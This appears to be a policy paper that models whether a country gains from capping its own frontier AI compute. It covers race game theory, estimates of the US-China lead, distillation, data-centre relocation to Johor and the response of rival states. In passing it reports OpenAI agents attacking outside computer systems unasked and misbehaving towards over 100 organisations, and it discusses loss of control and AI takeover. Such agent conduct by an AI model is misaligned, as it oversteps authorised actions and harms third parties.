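The answer depends mostly on the second judgement. If a Chinese project also had a 10% chance of ending in loss of control, the United States would do better to hold back as long as it thought Chinese dominance was less than about 44% as bad as loss of control.

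### When a moratorium is in a state's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* builds on the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but the loss from a catastrophe can be larger than the gain from a safe win. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, a rival's safe win is worth $1-W$, and a catastrophe is worth $-C$. $W$ is the winner's advantage, so at $W = 1$ the loser gets nothing. As before, a racing state accepts a safety level $s$ of 0.85 instead of 1. The risk depends only on the winner's safety level, so a win by a racing state has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe.

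If the laggard races, the front-runner still prefers to pause when

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{(1-s)/\sigma} - 1\right)L - 1,$$

where $\sigma$ is technological uncertainty and $L$ is the front-runner's chance of losing if both make the same choice. A pause is more attractive if catastrophe is worse, if winning matters less, if the lead is larger or if luck plays a bigger part. The table applies the paper's formulas to a front-runner that wins 75% of the time when both make the same choice, with $W = 1$.

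| Technological uncertainty | Front-runner joins a mutual pause if $C$ is at least | Front-runner pauses alone if $C$ is at least | Laggard joins a mutual pause if $C$ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 26 | 3.8 |

When uncertainty is 0.15, both states race if $C$ is below 1.4. Between 1.4 and 2.2, the front-runner pauses even though it knows the laggard will race, which the paper calls "Subversion". Above 2.2, both pause. When uncertainty is 0.05 and $C is between 3.8 and 26, each state pauses only if it expects the other to. Reducing the winner's advantage, $W$, also makes the front-runner willing to pause alone at a lower $C$. With uncertainty at 0.15, lowering $W$ from 1 to 0.7 halves that threshold from 1.4 to 0.7.

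These thresholds seem to favor pausing alone, since many people would put human extinction at far more than 1.4 times the value of winning, but they assume that a paused state can still win. "Pausing" in this model means developing more slowly and safely, and with uncertainty at 0.15, the front-runner wins 52% of the time when it pauses alone. If pausing meant giving up all chance of winning, the front-runner would never gain by pausing alone, however bad a catastrophe was, because the rival would always win and the risk would still be 15%. The model therefore gives more support to a cap that slows the home firms than to a ban that stops them.

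The paper's formula also ties the speed a state gains by racing to the risk it accepts. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, the threshold for how bad a catastrophe must be to justify pausing alone would fall from 1.4 to 0.9. A smaller risk would normally make pausing less attractive, but in the formula a safer race is also slower, so a state gives up less speed by pausing. If firms could race much faster for a small extra risk, which seems plausible, the formula would understate this threshold.

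The paper argues that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cites expert letters, opinion polls and government action from 2023 onwards. This is evidence that concern has spread, but it doesn't establish how governments weigh catastrophe against losing to a rival, which the condition requires. One of its examples, President Biden's executive order, did not outlast the change of administration.

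### When governments disagree about the hazard

Nobody has measured $h$, so a government has to act on a guess. Suppose again that $S$ is 100 and that $h$ is either 0.2 or 0.8. A government loses 6.75 if it adopts the cap of 12 when $h$ is 0.2, and 2.25 if it declines to cap when $h$ is 0.8. Because the state's payoff changes in proportion to $h$, only the government's average estimate of $h$ matters. If it thinks the two values are equally likely, the average is 0.5 and the threshold is exactly 100, so it has no reason to cap.

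A foreign government that sees little hazard can make a lone cap worse for the home state. Suppose it wants leadership for its own sake and responds to the cap by paying half of its firm's costs. The foreign firm's effort rises to about 49, and the home state leads only 42% of the time. World effort is then 85, above the 75 in the original race, so the home state has lost its lead and the hazard has increased. If the foreign government had already been paying the subsidy, the home firms would have chosen about 12 units each even without the cap, so the cap would change very little.

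Governments can also agree that the race is dangerous but disagree about whose effort is more dangerous. If the home state believes foreign effort is twice as dangerous as its own, with $h_H$ still at 0.8, its threshold falls from 130 to 90 and it no longer caps at $S = 100$. A foreign government with the opposite belief could leave its own firms uncapped for the same reason. Evidence that AI is dangerous in general would raise both states' estimates of the danger without resolving this disagreement, but evidence about how dangerous each country's own programme is could change their decisions.

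## How much of its lead would a capped country lose?

If China can keep up its present pace without new American models to copy, the United States could delay its own frontier by about four to nine months, roughly the size of its lead, before China overtook it. If China's pace depends heavily on copying, as two rough estimates suggest, the United States could delay considerably longer under a moderate cap.

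### The claim that a cap cedes leadership

In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, American leaders gave China as the reason to refuse. President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He said there could be guardrails. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he expected China to use it to overtake the United States. He thought hurried regulation by Congress would also lose the race, and he preferred to let companies lead on safety.

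Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026). At a House hearing the following week, Representative Stephen Lynch suggested that if nobody can control a superintelligence, it may not matter whether good or bad people build it. Bessent answered that it does matter, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *美财长放话：这是反制中国的一种方式* (2026). In terms of the four-firm example, Bessent was arguing that leadership is worth a great deal, while Lynch was suggesting that the shared hazard could make it worthless.

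None of these statements includes an estimate of how fast a cap would use up the lead. However, even a brief lapse could be permanent, on an argument in *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026). It quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence firm Anduril, who thinks a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up. During the Cold War, the United States could have closed a missile gap by building missiles faster. But better AI helps build the next generation of AI, so the country in front also improves faster.

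Amodei shares part of this worry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and partly because he thinks a halt is infeasible and would sacrifice great benefits. But in the earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that American firms must slow down, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to make models safer.

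Amodei's plan has companies in democracies agree on limits, with government help where the law is an obstacle, while the United States seeks an understanding with China and keeps its controls on chip exports. He expects coordinated pacing to preserve the American lead. In November he added an outline for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He therefore doesn't necessarily object to a national cap that slows frontier AI development, though he does object to one that stops it.

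David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, NPR reported. He wrote that they needed nobody's permission and were probably motivated in part by fear of lawsuits. This is hard to reconcile with Trump's position, because a voluntary slowdown by the leading American firms would shrink the national lead just as a legal cap would.

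### How large is the American lead?

The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that American models were four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. In November, Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months in *America and China*, an article in the Hoover Institution's magazine, Freedom Frequency. The later range is slightly higher, but the two are separate judgements made without a common measure, so they are weak evidence that the gap has grown. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had expected it to grow as export controls limited China's access to chips.

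The lead in compute is much larger. Parrack (2026) puts it at about 9 to 1 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought. Wang puts it at about 7 to 1 and thinks the gap is still widening.

The United States has much more compute than China but leads by only a few months, partly because several American firms divide that compute among themselves and repeat much of each other's work. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. Extra compute also has diminishing returns, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He therefore estimates that the American lab does research only about 1.9 times as fast when both labs' models are equally capable.

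Even that should produce a growing gap. If Chinese labs worked at 1/1.9 (about 53%) of the American speed and learned nothing from American work, they would fall behind by almost another half month every month. A gap that stays below a year suggests that they do learn from American work, or that Parrack's figure overstates the American advantage. These two explanations have opposite implications for a cap.

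Parrack argues more broadly that model quality is only part of leadership. Pacing, as he defines it, limits research but not the use of finished models. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run models and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American firms each had to match China's research compute separately, the ratio would fall to 15 to 1, or to 11 to 1 if the United States started with Wang's compute ratio of 7 to 1.

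This is a good reason to doubt that losing a small lead in model quality would mean losing everything. It is a weaker reason if a slightly better model is enough to win the contest, as in an all-pay auction. For example, one copy of a model that can find a security flaw may be worth more than nine copies of a model that can't.

### How long can a lead last?

Suppose the home state is $L$ months ahead and slows to a fraction $v$ of its rival's speed. Each month the rival makes a month of progress and the home state makes $v$ months of progress, so the gap shrinks by $1-v$. The lead therefore lasts

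$$\frac{L}{1-v}$$

months. If the United States is six months ahead and halts completely, China draws level in six months. At half speed the lead lasts a year, and at three quarters of China's speed it lasts two years.

These durations can make a cap seem to delay progress more than it does. During the year at half speed, American firms still make six months of progress, so the cap has delayed them by only six months when China catches up. A gentler cap, at three-quarters speed, spreads the same six-month delay over two years. As long as the rival's speed stays the same, the home state can delay any milestone by at most its original lead and still reach it first.

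By this reckoning, the United States would lose its lead if it alone took the extra year or two that Amodei wants. A more specific proposal has the same problem. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest limiting capability research to a set share of each firm's compute, which independent auditors would verify. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. If the United States had a six-month lead and adopted the limit while China continued at full speed, China would reach the intelligence explosion six months before the United States.

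The AI Futures Project thinks China's speed depends partly on what American firms do, which that calculation does not account for. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, even though the American lead is only four to eight months.

### How copying ties the follower to the leader

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves a developer that is behind much of the work of discovering how to get good answers. It helps less with overtaking the leader, because the strong model's answers contain little that would make the new model better than the strong one.

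American officials say Chinese firms use distillation on a large scale. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused leading Chinese AI companies of aggressive, targeted distillation campaigns, 观察者网 reported. Bessent told Congress that distillation was a polite scientific word for theft. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the accusations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use the technique. Both sides could be right about the facts, since the technique is common and the dispute is partly about whether the firms had permission. Neither side's statement shows how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Wang credits it with helping Chinese engineers stay close behind the American labs.

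A follower can also steal the algorithms behind a model or its weights, the numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run the model. The AI Futures Project argues that American restraint would slow China through all these channels, because Chinese firms would have less capable models to distil from and less advanced work to steal.

To include this effect, measure progress in months of American progress without a cap. Let $u$ be the speed that China could maintain with no new American work to copy, and $v$ the speed of the capped American firms. If $v$ is below $u$, the lead lasts

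$$\frac{L}{u-v}$$

months. If American firms halt, $v$ is zero, so a lead of six months that lasts a year implies that $u$ is 0.5. The AI Futures Project's whole range of four to eight months implies a value between one third and two thirds. Parrack's estimate of research speeds gives 0.53. The two approaches differ, one starting from the time needed to catch up and the other from compute, but both put China's own research at about half the American speed. Both are rough, and the agreement could be a coincidence.

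The table uses this to illustrate the effect of compute caps. It assumes a six-month lead and firms that would otherwise spend 64% of their compute on capability research, as in an example from Larsen and Dean. Parrack's figures imply that research speed grows with about the square root of compute, so capping that share at 15% would cut American research speed to $\sqrt{15/64}$, or 48%, of its uncapped level.

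| Cap on capability research | American speed compared with no cap | Lead lasts if China keeps its present speed | Lead lasts if China slows to 53% | American delay by the time that lead is gone, if China slows to 53% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 48% | 12 months | about 10 years | about 5 years |
| 10% | 40% | 10 months | 3½ years | 26 months |
| 5% | 28% | 8 months | 2 years | 17 months |
| 0% | 0% | 6 months | 11 months | 11 months |

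If China keeps its present speed, the delay is six months in every row. If it slows to 53%, a looser cap causes a longer delay than a halt, because the United States stays nearly as fast as China and loses its lead very slowly. Above a cap of about 18%, American firms would be at least as fast as China's own research, and the lead would not shrink. The ten-year figure for a 15% cap is fragile because it depends on a difference of five percentage points between the two speeds. If China's own speed were 60% instead of 53%, the lead under that cap would last a little over four years.

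The truth probably lies between the two cases. A cap on new American models would not remove those already released, so a Chinese developer six months behind could keep distilling from them until it caught up. China might therefore close most of the gap at nearly its present speed and slow down only afterwards. In that case the United States would lose its lead quickly, but China would be slow to build its own.

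The design of the cap affects how much rivals can copy. The AI Futures Project's compute floors would push more chips into serving customers, which would make the models' outputs easier to collect unless firms got better at spotting distillation. Under its rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research, firms would sell models before they could use them for their own research. Chinese developers could then distil from a new model while American researchers still had to use an older one.

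The project also sees it as a weakness that its preferred risk ceiling slows firms mostly at the end. If security is poor, it may be better to slow them earlier, when there is less worth stealing.

However, Bessent told Congress that more American open-source AI was the key to competing with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Open-source models may win customers from Chinese developers, but publishing a model's weights also gives competitors what they would otherwise have to steal or imitate.

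### Using the time to protect the lead

The AI Futures Project believes that American firms are far from secure against a foreign state, and that racing to superhuman AI could therefore give China the same capabilities almost immediately. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" for this reason. Citing 2024 RAND research, he argues that the labs are not on course to protect themselves against state hackers and would probably need government help.

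A firm that slows down while improving its security could end up further ahead when it reaches a dangerous level of capability. Suppose the United States would reach that level six months before China, but there is a 60% chance that China steals the model and erases the lead. The expected lead is then 40% of six months, or 2.4 months. If the United States uses two months of its lead to improve security and cuts the chance of theft to 30%, the expected lead rises to 70% of four months, or 2.8 months. These probabilities are invented for illustration. In this example, the two-month delay increases the expected lead if it brings the chance of theft below 40%.

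This argument supports a short, early slowdown better than a long one, because each further month gives up as much of the lead as the one before but probably adds less security. It also depends on firms using the staff and money freed by a cap on capability research to guard their weights, which a bare compute limit does not require. Theft would not erase the advantage in compute, since a state with a stolen model still needs chips to run it.

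Parrack suggests that a slower pace might also lose less time than it seems, because it could prevent setbacks. In 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company had to notify more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved towards them. A steadier pace that prevented these setbacks might have been no slower overall. That seems plausible for modest restraint. A firm that loses two months a year to accidents moves at 83% of full speed, so a firm that avoided them by moving at 85% would be slightly ahead. But the caps in the table cut research speed to less than half, and avoiding accidents could recover only a small part of the lost speed.

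### Pooling, smuggling and losing the lead by accident

Parrack considers three ways the compute advantage might fail to protect the United States: China could pool its compute, export controls could fail, or the United States could lose its lead by mistake.

Pooling matters because the 9 to 1 ratio compares countries, whereas research happens inside firms. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one lab to match the American ones. When the leading American cluster held about 100,000 chips, the paper judged that China had enough to match a training run of that size, and possibly enough to keep pace as clusters grew to several hundred thousand. It expected keeping pace to become harder by 2030, when a single leading model might need millions of chips.

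Suppose pooling tripled the compute of China's best lab. By the square-root rule, the lab's own speed would rise from 53% to 93% of the uncapped American speed. The six-month lead would then last 14 months instead of about ten years under a 15% cap, and 9 months instead of two years under a 5% cap. Pooling could therefore remove most of the extra time that China's dependence on copying gives the United States.

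Beijing might find this harder than it sounds. Merged firms may spend less than they would separately, as in the earlier example of pooling, unless their government orders otherwise. Wang thinks the Chinese state is good at concentrating resources on huge projects, but he also describes entrepreneurs who fear the state. A cap on American firms might persuade Beijing to try, since it would bring the lead within reach.

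Export controls raise the cost of the foreign side's effort. In the lottery between two states, this handicap could stop the rival from speeding up when the leader capped itself. The controls do seem to be holding China back. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, David Feith said that China's best AI chips are much less capable than America's and are falling further behind, in significant part because of the controls. Wang thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to approach the leading American ones.

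The gap is smaller for the chips that Washington has been willing to let China buy. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* compares Nvidia's H200, which is well behind the American frontier, with Huawei's 910C, then China's best chip. The H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of memory). Allowing such sales gives Chinese labs better hardware than they can get at home, which works against a cap that depends on those labs being short of chips.

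Smuggling also weakens the handicap. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes enforcement as leaky and predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow China. Congress has been considering a Chip Security Act that would make companies verify where their chips are. Beijing itself adds to the handicap by pressing Chinese labs to buy domestic chips, according to Wang.

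If the controls failed completely and China's best lab had as much compute as an American one, its own research would be about as fast as uncapped American research. The lead would then last no longer than in the table's pessimistic column, or 12 months under a 15% cap. Electricity would probably not slow China down much. Wang reports that it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States, so chips are its main constraint. This makes the controls more important to a capped country than to an uncapped one. (They could also serve as a threat in negotiations, which is how Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would use limits on trade.)

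A capped country could lose its lead by accident because nobody knows exactly how long the lead is. The AI Futures Project answers that the United States can speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. If Washington halted development for nine months, the top of Wang's range, but the lead was really four months, the bottom of the AI Futures Project's, China would be five months ahead when American firms restarted, assuming it kept its present speed. If China slowed to 53% of that speed, it would be less than one month ahead, and American firms, moving faster, would catch up in about two months.

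Brose's argument about self-improving AI applies to what happens after such a mistake. For China to stay ahead in the second case, its better models would have to nearly double the speed of its research to cancel the American advantage in compute. A lead of less than a month seems unlikely to do that, but a lead of five months might, if AI were doing most of the research by then. The danger of an irrecoverable loss is therefore greatest for a long halt late in AI development, and much smaller for a moderate cap that the government can lift quickly. Lifting it quickly requires good intelligence about Chinese models, including unreleased ones.

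### How much security does the lead buy?

Losing leadership is a reason to reject a cap only if the lead is worth more than the safety the cap would provide. An article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States cannot regulate AI because China will not. Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that giving up regulation adds little security, because capabilities spread too quickly for the resulting lead to last, while the dangers of unregulated AI remain.

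A lead of four to nine months lends some support to Abiri's argument. If China can copy a new American capability within months, weakening safety rules to get it slightly earlier brings only a short advantage. But the argument is weaker for capabilities that a country could use decisively within those months, and Bessent and Brose evidently have such capabilities in mind. It also supports keeping ordinary safety rules, which may slow development only a little, more strongly than it supports a compute cap, which is meant to slow development.

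In the AI Futures Project's worked example, which is the source of Gan's 75% risk, careful domestic regulation could reduce that risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project would loosen the limits if China accelerated and tighten them if China adopted similar rules. Both percentages are illustrative, and someone who puts the initial risk at 5% would see much less reason to use the lead for safety.

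Even the more hopeful estimates suggest that a country acting alone could probably not slow down for long. The AI Futures Project expects domestic pacing to gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years or decades. Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to put a more durable policy in place. Hal Brands, in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), also thinks the United States can slow down and stay ahead, but wants it to make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return. According to Hsiao's *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (2026), Amodei concedes that a limit both countries could verify may not be achievable.

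## Does capped computing move to other countries?

Some computing would probably move abroad, but new sites take about two years or more to build. How much moves depends on what the cap legally covers. If it covers only data centres at home, a firm can expand abroad. If it also covers the firm's computing elsewhere and the chips it uses, much less can move, because only a few firms do frontier research and they buy their chips from a few suppliers.

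In the four-firm example, leakage came from a foreign rival that tried harder. With relocation, the home firm's own research continues in another country, or the chips it no longer uses run there instead.

### Territory, nationality or chips

A state can cap computing on its territory, computing by its own firms anywhere, or computing on chips whose sale it controls. Sanders's data centre bill is mainly territorial, though it would also restrict chip exports. Aguirre's sketch of an American cap combines all three.

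Suppose a home firm uses 60 units of compute for capability research at home and 40 in a third country. Ten of the 40 run on chips whose sale the home state doesn't control. The home state then limits each firm to 30 units. (The numbers are an illustration.)

| What the cap covers | What the firm can use at once | What could happen later |
|---|---|---|
| Computing on home territory | 30 at home and 40 abroad, or 70 | The firm moves its 30 idle units abroad and is back to 100 |
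| Home firms, wherever they compute | 30 | Foreign firms buy or rent the other 70 |
| Chips whose sale the home state controls | 30, plus 10 on other chips, or 40 | The firm gets more of the other chips, if anyone will sell them |

The territorial rule does little for safety once the firm has moved, because a catastrophe abroad would harm the home state too. But the home state keeps most of its lead, since a home firm still controls all 100 units. The main loss is that another government can now tax the data centre, inspect it or cut off its power.

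Under a nationality rule, the home firm cannot get around the cap by moving chips, but foreign firms can use whatever computing it gives up, even inside the home country. Total effort could stay at 100 while the home firm's part fell to 30. Adding a territorial rule would stop foreign firms from using the spare chips in the home country, but not from taking over the 40 units abroad.

The chip rule also applies to foreign buyers, because anyone who used those chips for capability research would face the same limit. It is the hardest rule to enforce, since the home state has to know what customers do with the chips after the sale. It also gives other countries a reason to make their own chips.

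### Singapore's pause and Johor's boom

The closest real case to a territorial cap is Singapore's pause on new data centres from 2019 to 2022. The government stopped releasing state land for them and halted their development on existing state land, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). It had approved 768 megawatts of capacity in five years, up from 307 in the five years before.

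The pause limited buildings and the power they use, so a company could still train any AI model it liked in an existing data centre. Its purpose was to manage the industry's use of electricity and water in line with climate commitments (Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information, *MCI's response to PQ on advancements in Data Centre efficiency*, 2024).

The Malaysian state of Johor is just across the water from Singapore. According to Mah's *Johor*, the state's first data centre dates to 2020 and was built by Keppel, a Singaporean company. Keppel could expand there because the pause applied to land in Singapore, not to Singaporean firms.

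| Operating capacity | Singapore | Johor |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 1,000 MW | 10 MW |
| End of 2024 | 1,072 MW | 397 MW |
| Mid-2025 | | 487 MW |
| Mid-2026 | 1,118 MW | 1,110 MW |

The 2021 figure for Singapore comes from the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022), and the one for Johor comes from a state committee cited in Fulcrum's *Data Centres, Energy Demand and Sustainability*. The later figures are consultancies' counts that appear in BeBeez's *The past, present, and future of Johor* (2025), AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), DC Byte's *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025) and TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026). They may not all measure the same thing. In February 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information put the country's total at more than 1,400 MW in *MDDI's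 Response to PQ on Data on Total Number and Load Capacity* (2026).

Much larger figures for Johor, such as 1,300 or 1,500 MW for 2024, include sites that were still unfinished. Counts of future capacity are especially imprecise. In August 2026, TechRepublic reported a pipeline of 8,542 MW, while Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026) gave 602 MW under construction and 2,486 MW planned.

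### How much did the pause cause?

AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) calls Johor the "overwhelming" beneficiary of the pause and puts the benefit at 35 billion dollars. A rough calculation suggests that the pause explains why the boom started better than it explains how large the boom became.

Singapore approved about 154 MW a year before the pause, so three years without approvals blocked about 460 MW. Johor added about 390 MW between the start of 2021 and the end of 2024, so the pause could account for all of Johor's growth in that period if every blocked project went there. But Johor had added 1,100 MW by mid-2026, and the blocked 460 MW is only 42% of that. It is less than 7% of the 7,000 MW that AsiaOne reports Johor will have once current plans are complete.

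The true share could be lower than 42%, because some of the blocked demand went elsewhere. BeBeez reports that much of it went to the area around Kuala Lumpur. The share could also be higher. If Singapore's approvals had kept growing as fast as over the previous decade, the pause would have blocked about 940 MW, or 85% of Johor's growth. That pace seems unlikely to have continued, since Singapore paused approvals because it found it hard to sustain.

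Singapore also kept rationing capacity after 2022. Its first competitive call awarded 80 MW, DC Byte reports. The second drew more than 20 proposals, and in August 2026 the government gave four operators 50 MW each, according to Xinhua's *Singapore allocates 200MW data center capacity to 4 operators* (2026). Together, the two calls awarded less capacity than Singapore would have approved in two years at the old rate. Singapore's restrictions as a whole therefore probably pushed out more capacity than the pause alone did. The rating agency Fitch, whose analysis Business Today carries, expects much of the demand left unmet by the latest call to move to Johor.

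Johor also had its own attractions. AMRO, the regional economic monitor, lists cheap electricity, plentiful water, closeness to Singapore's undersea cables and a neutral position between the United States and China. The AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022 created demand for very large sites, which Singapore would have struggled to fit in any case. Fulcrum reports that from 2023 Malaysia also cut the wait for a grid connection to about one year, down from three to four.

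The Indonesian island of Batam is also close to Singapore, but it had only 8 MW of data-centre capacity operating in July 2025, against Johor's 487 MW, according to DC Byte. Singapore's restrictions were evidently not enough to start a boom there. Whether computing moves out of a capped country therefore depends partly on whether another government is willing and able to supply land and power quickly.

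### What the economics of pollution adds

Economists have studied the same problem in climate policy, where one country limits its emissions and others do not. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, analysed a country that cuts pollution by more than its own interest requires. Other countries respond by cutting less, so at best total emissions fall by less than the country's own extra cut. Total emissions can rise if the country acts before negotiating a treaty, because its early cut changes what the others will agree to.

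A simple example shows where the response comes from. Suppose each extra unit of pollution does more harm than the last. When the home country cuts its emissions, the foreign country's next unit becomes less harmful, so the foreign country has less reason to pay for cuts of its own. Let $b$ be the amount by which the benefit of a further cut falls with each unit already cut anywhere, and $c$ the amount by which the foreign country's cost of a further cut rises with each unit it cuts itself. For every extra unit the home country cuts, the foreign country then cuts

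$$\frac{b}{b+c}$$

units less. If $c$ is three times $b$, a quarter of the home country's effort is lost. If every unit of pollution is equally harmful, $b$ is zero and nothing is lost.

In this example, the foreign government does less because the home country has done more, and no factory moves. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, call this free riding and distinguish it from carbon leakage, in which trade shifts polluting production to countries with looser limits. They also describe an income effect, in which trade changes countries' incomes and therefore how much they will pay for a cleaner environment.

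In economic models of climate policy, carbon leakage is generally between about 5% and 30% of the original cut. The 23% leakage in the four-firm example falls in that range by coincidence, because it comes from a rival competing for a prize and not from production moving.

Brandt (2013) reaches the opposite conclusion to Hoel when the country making the cut knows more than others about the damage. If its cut credibly signals that the damage is high, other countries cut more too.

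Compute resembles polluting industry in that firms can put data centres in many countries, and a catastrophe would do harm far from its source, as greenhouse gas emissions do. Compute differs from polluting industry in three ways that matter for a cap.

A nationality rule, which follows a country's firms abroad, is much more practical for AI than for carbon because frontier AI has far fewer producers. A climate law that followed every steelmaker abroad would be hard to run, but a handful of AI firms do most of the research that a cap targets. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

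Scarce chips could make leakage worse. Suppose factories can make only 100 chips a year, and a cap leads home firms to buy 40 instead of 75. The price falls until other buyers take the 35 chips that home firms no longer buy, so leakage in hardware is 100%, well above the usual range for carbon. Leakage in frontier research would be smaller, because many of those buyers would use the chips for ordinary business. A cap like the AI Futures Project's compute floors would also free fewer chips, since home firms would still want them to serve customers.

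Even a low leakage rate could be damaging if a small lead decides the contest. A foreign steelmaker that gains 10% of a capped country's output only gains sales, but a foreign AI firm that gains the same share of its compute might overtake the home firms.

### How much could move today?

In the short run, little computing could move abroad. The United States had about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Even if American firms could use all the rest, including China's, they would have only a third as much compute abroad as the United States has at home. The major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than a single Amazon site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses.

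Spare space is scarce as well. TechRepublic reported that only 0.7% of the space in Johor's shared data centres was vacant in August 2026. If the same share of all Johor's operating capacity were vacant, that would be about 8 MW. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was already using more than 200 MW in December 2025.

A territorial cap could lose its effect most quickly if a firm that already has data centres abroad does its research there and uses its domestic ones to serve customers. How much research the firm could move this way depends on how much it has already built overseas.

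New sites take longer to open. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes 22 months from approval to operation in the United Arab Emirates (not counting any delay from the war with Iran), 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. These estimates exclude the search for land and early planning. A one-year cap would therefore end before most of the sites built abroad in response had opened.

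Delays abroad would not stop firms from moving if the cap were permanent. The same report estimates that a year's delay costs a 100 MW American data centre about 5.5% of its lifetime value. By that measure, the extra 18 months in Germany would cost firms about 8%, much less than they would lose by not building. A ban on construction, like the one in Sanders's bill, therefore gives firms a strong reason to build abroad. A limit on research gives them a weaker reason, because their data centres at home can still earn money from customers.

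Host countries also limit data centres. Between June and October 2024, Johor rejected about 30% of data centre applications, mostly because of their resource use, according to AMRO. Such limits may do little to keep out frontier research, since TechRepublic reports that Malaysia has restricted approvals for other data centres while still giving priority to AI. If Malaysia became stricter, some projects would probably go to Thailand, where interest was already growing, according to one analyst who spoke to Reuters.

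Chip supply rules could limit relocation more than any of this, but the United States would have to change their purpose. Its present controls are mainly meant to keep advanced chips from China. American cloud companies are expanding in Malaysia, and the controls would not by themselves stop an American firm from doing research there that the cap restricts at home. But Washington could make obeying the cap a condition of receiving the chips.

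Malaysia already has some of the controls that such a condition would require. BeBeez reports that Malaysia began requiring permits for moving American AI chips in July 2025, partly because it feared losing access to them. Chai (2026), in *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom*, finds that American controls increasingly put duties on host countries and data centre operators. Chai also estimates that Chinese companies may use Malaysian data centres as much as American companies do, or more. Malaysia therefore has a reason to keep both as customers, and might resist a rule that made it police American research while Chinese firms in nearby data centres faced no cap.

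## Would other states match a national cap?

China has little reason to match an American cap that would stay in place whatever China did. It has more reason to accept a deal in which both countries hold back, if it doesn't expect to win by racing and each side would quickly notice the other cheating. The United States has no cap for China to match, so the evidence comes from models and what the two governments have said.

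The AI Futures Project thinks China might match an American cap with its own because it also wants AI development to be safe. The two national caps would then work much like an international one. An American cap could lead China to do this by making it feel less need to hurry, by persuading it that the danger is real, by showing that a government can enforce a limit, or by serving as an offer that depends on China's response.

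### What matching is worth

In the four-firm example, three home firms and one foreign firm each spend 18.75, and the home state leads 75% of the time. Suppose the home state caps each of its firms at 10 and the foreign state matches the cap. Every firm's effort falls by the same proportion, so the home state still leads 75% of the time, but world effort falls from 75 to 40.

| | World effort | Home state's chance of leading | Profit of each home firm | Foreign firm's profit |
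|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | 75 | 75% | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Only home firms capped at 10 | 54.8 | 55% | 8.3 | 20.5 |
| All four firms capped at 10 | 40 | 75% | 15 | 15 |
| Only the foreign firm capped at 10 | 71.3 | 86% | 8.2 | 4.0 |

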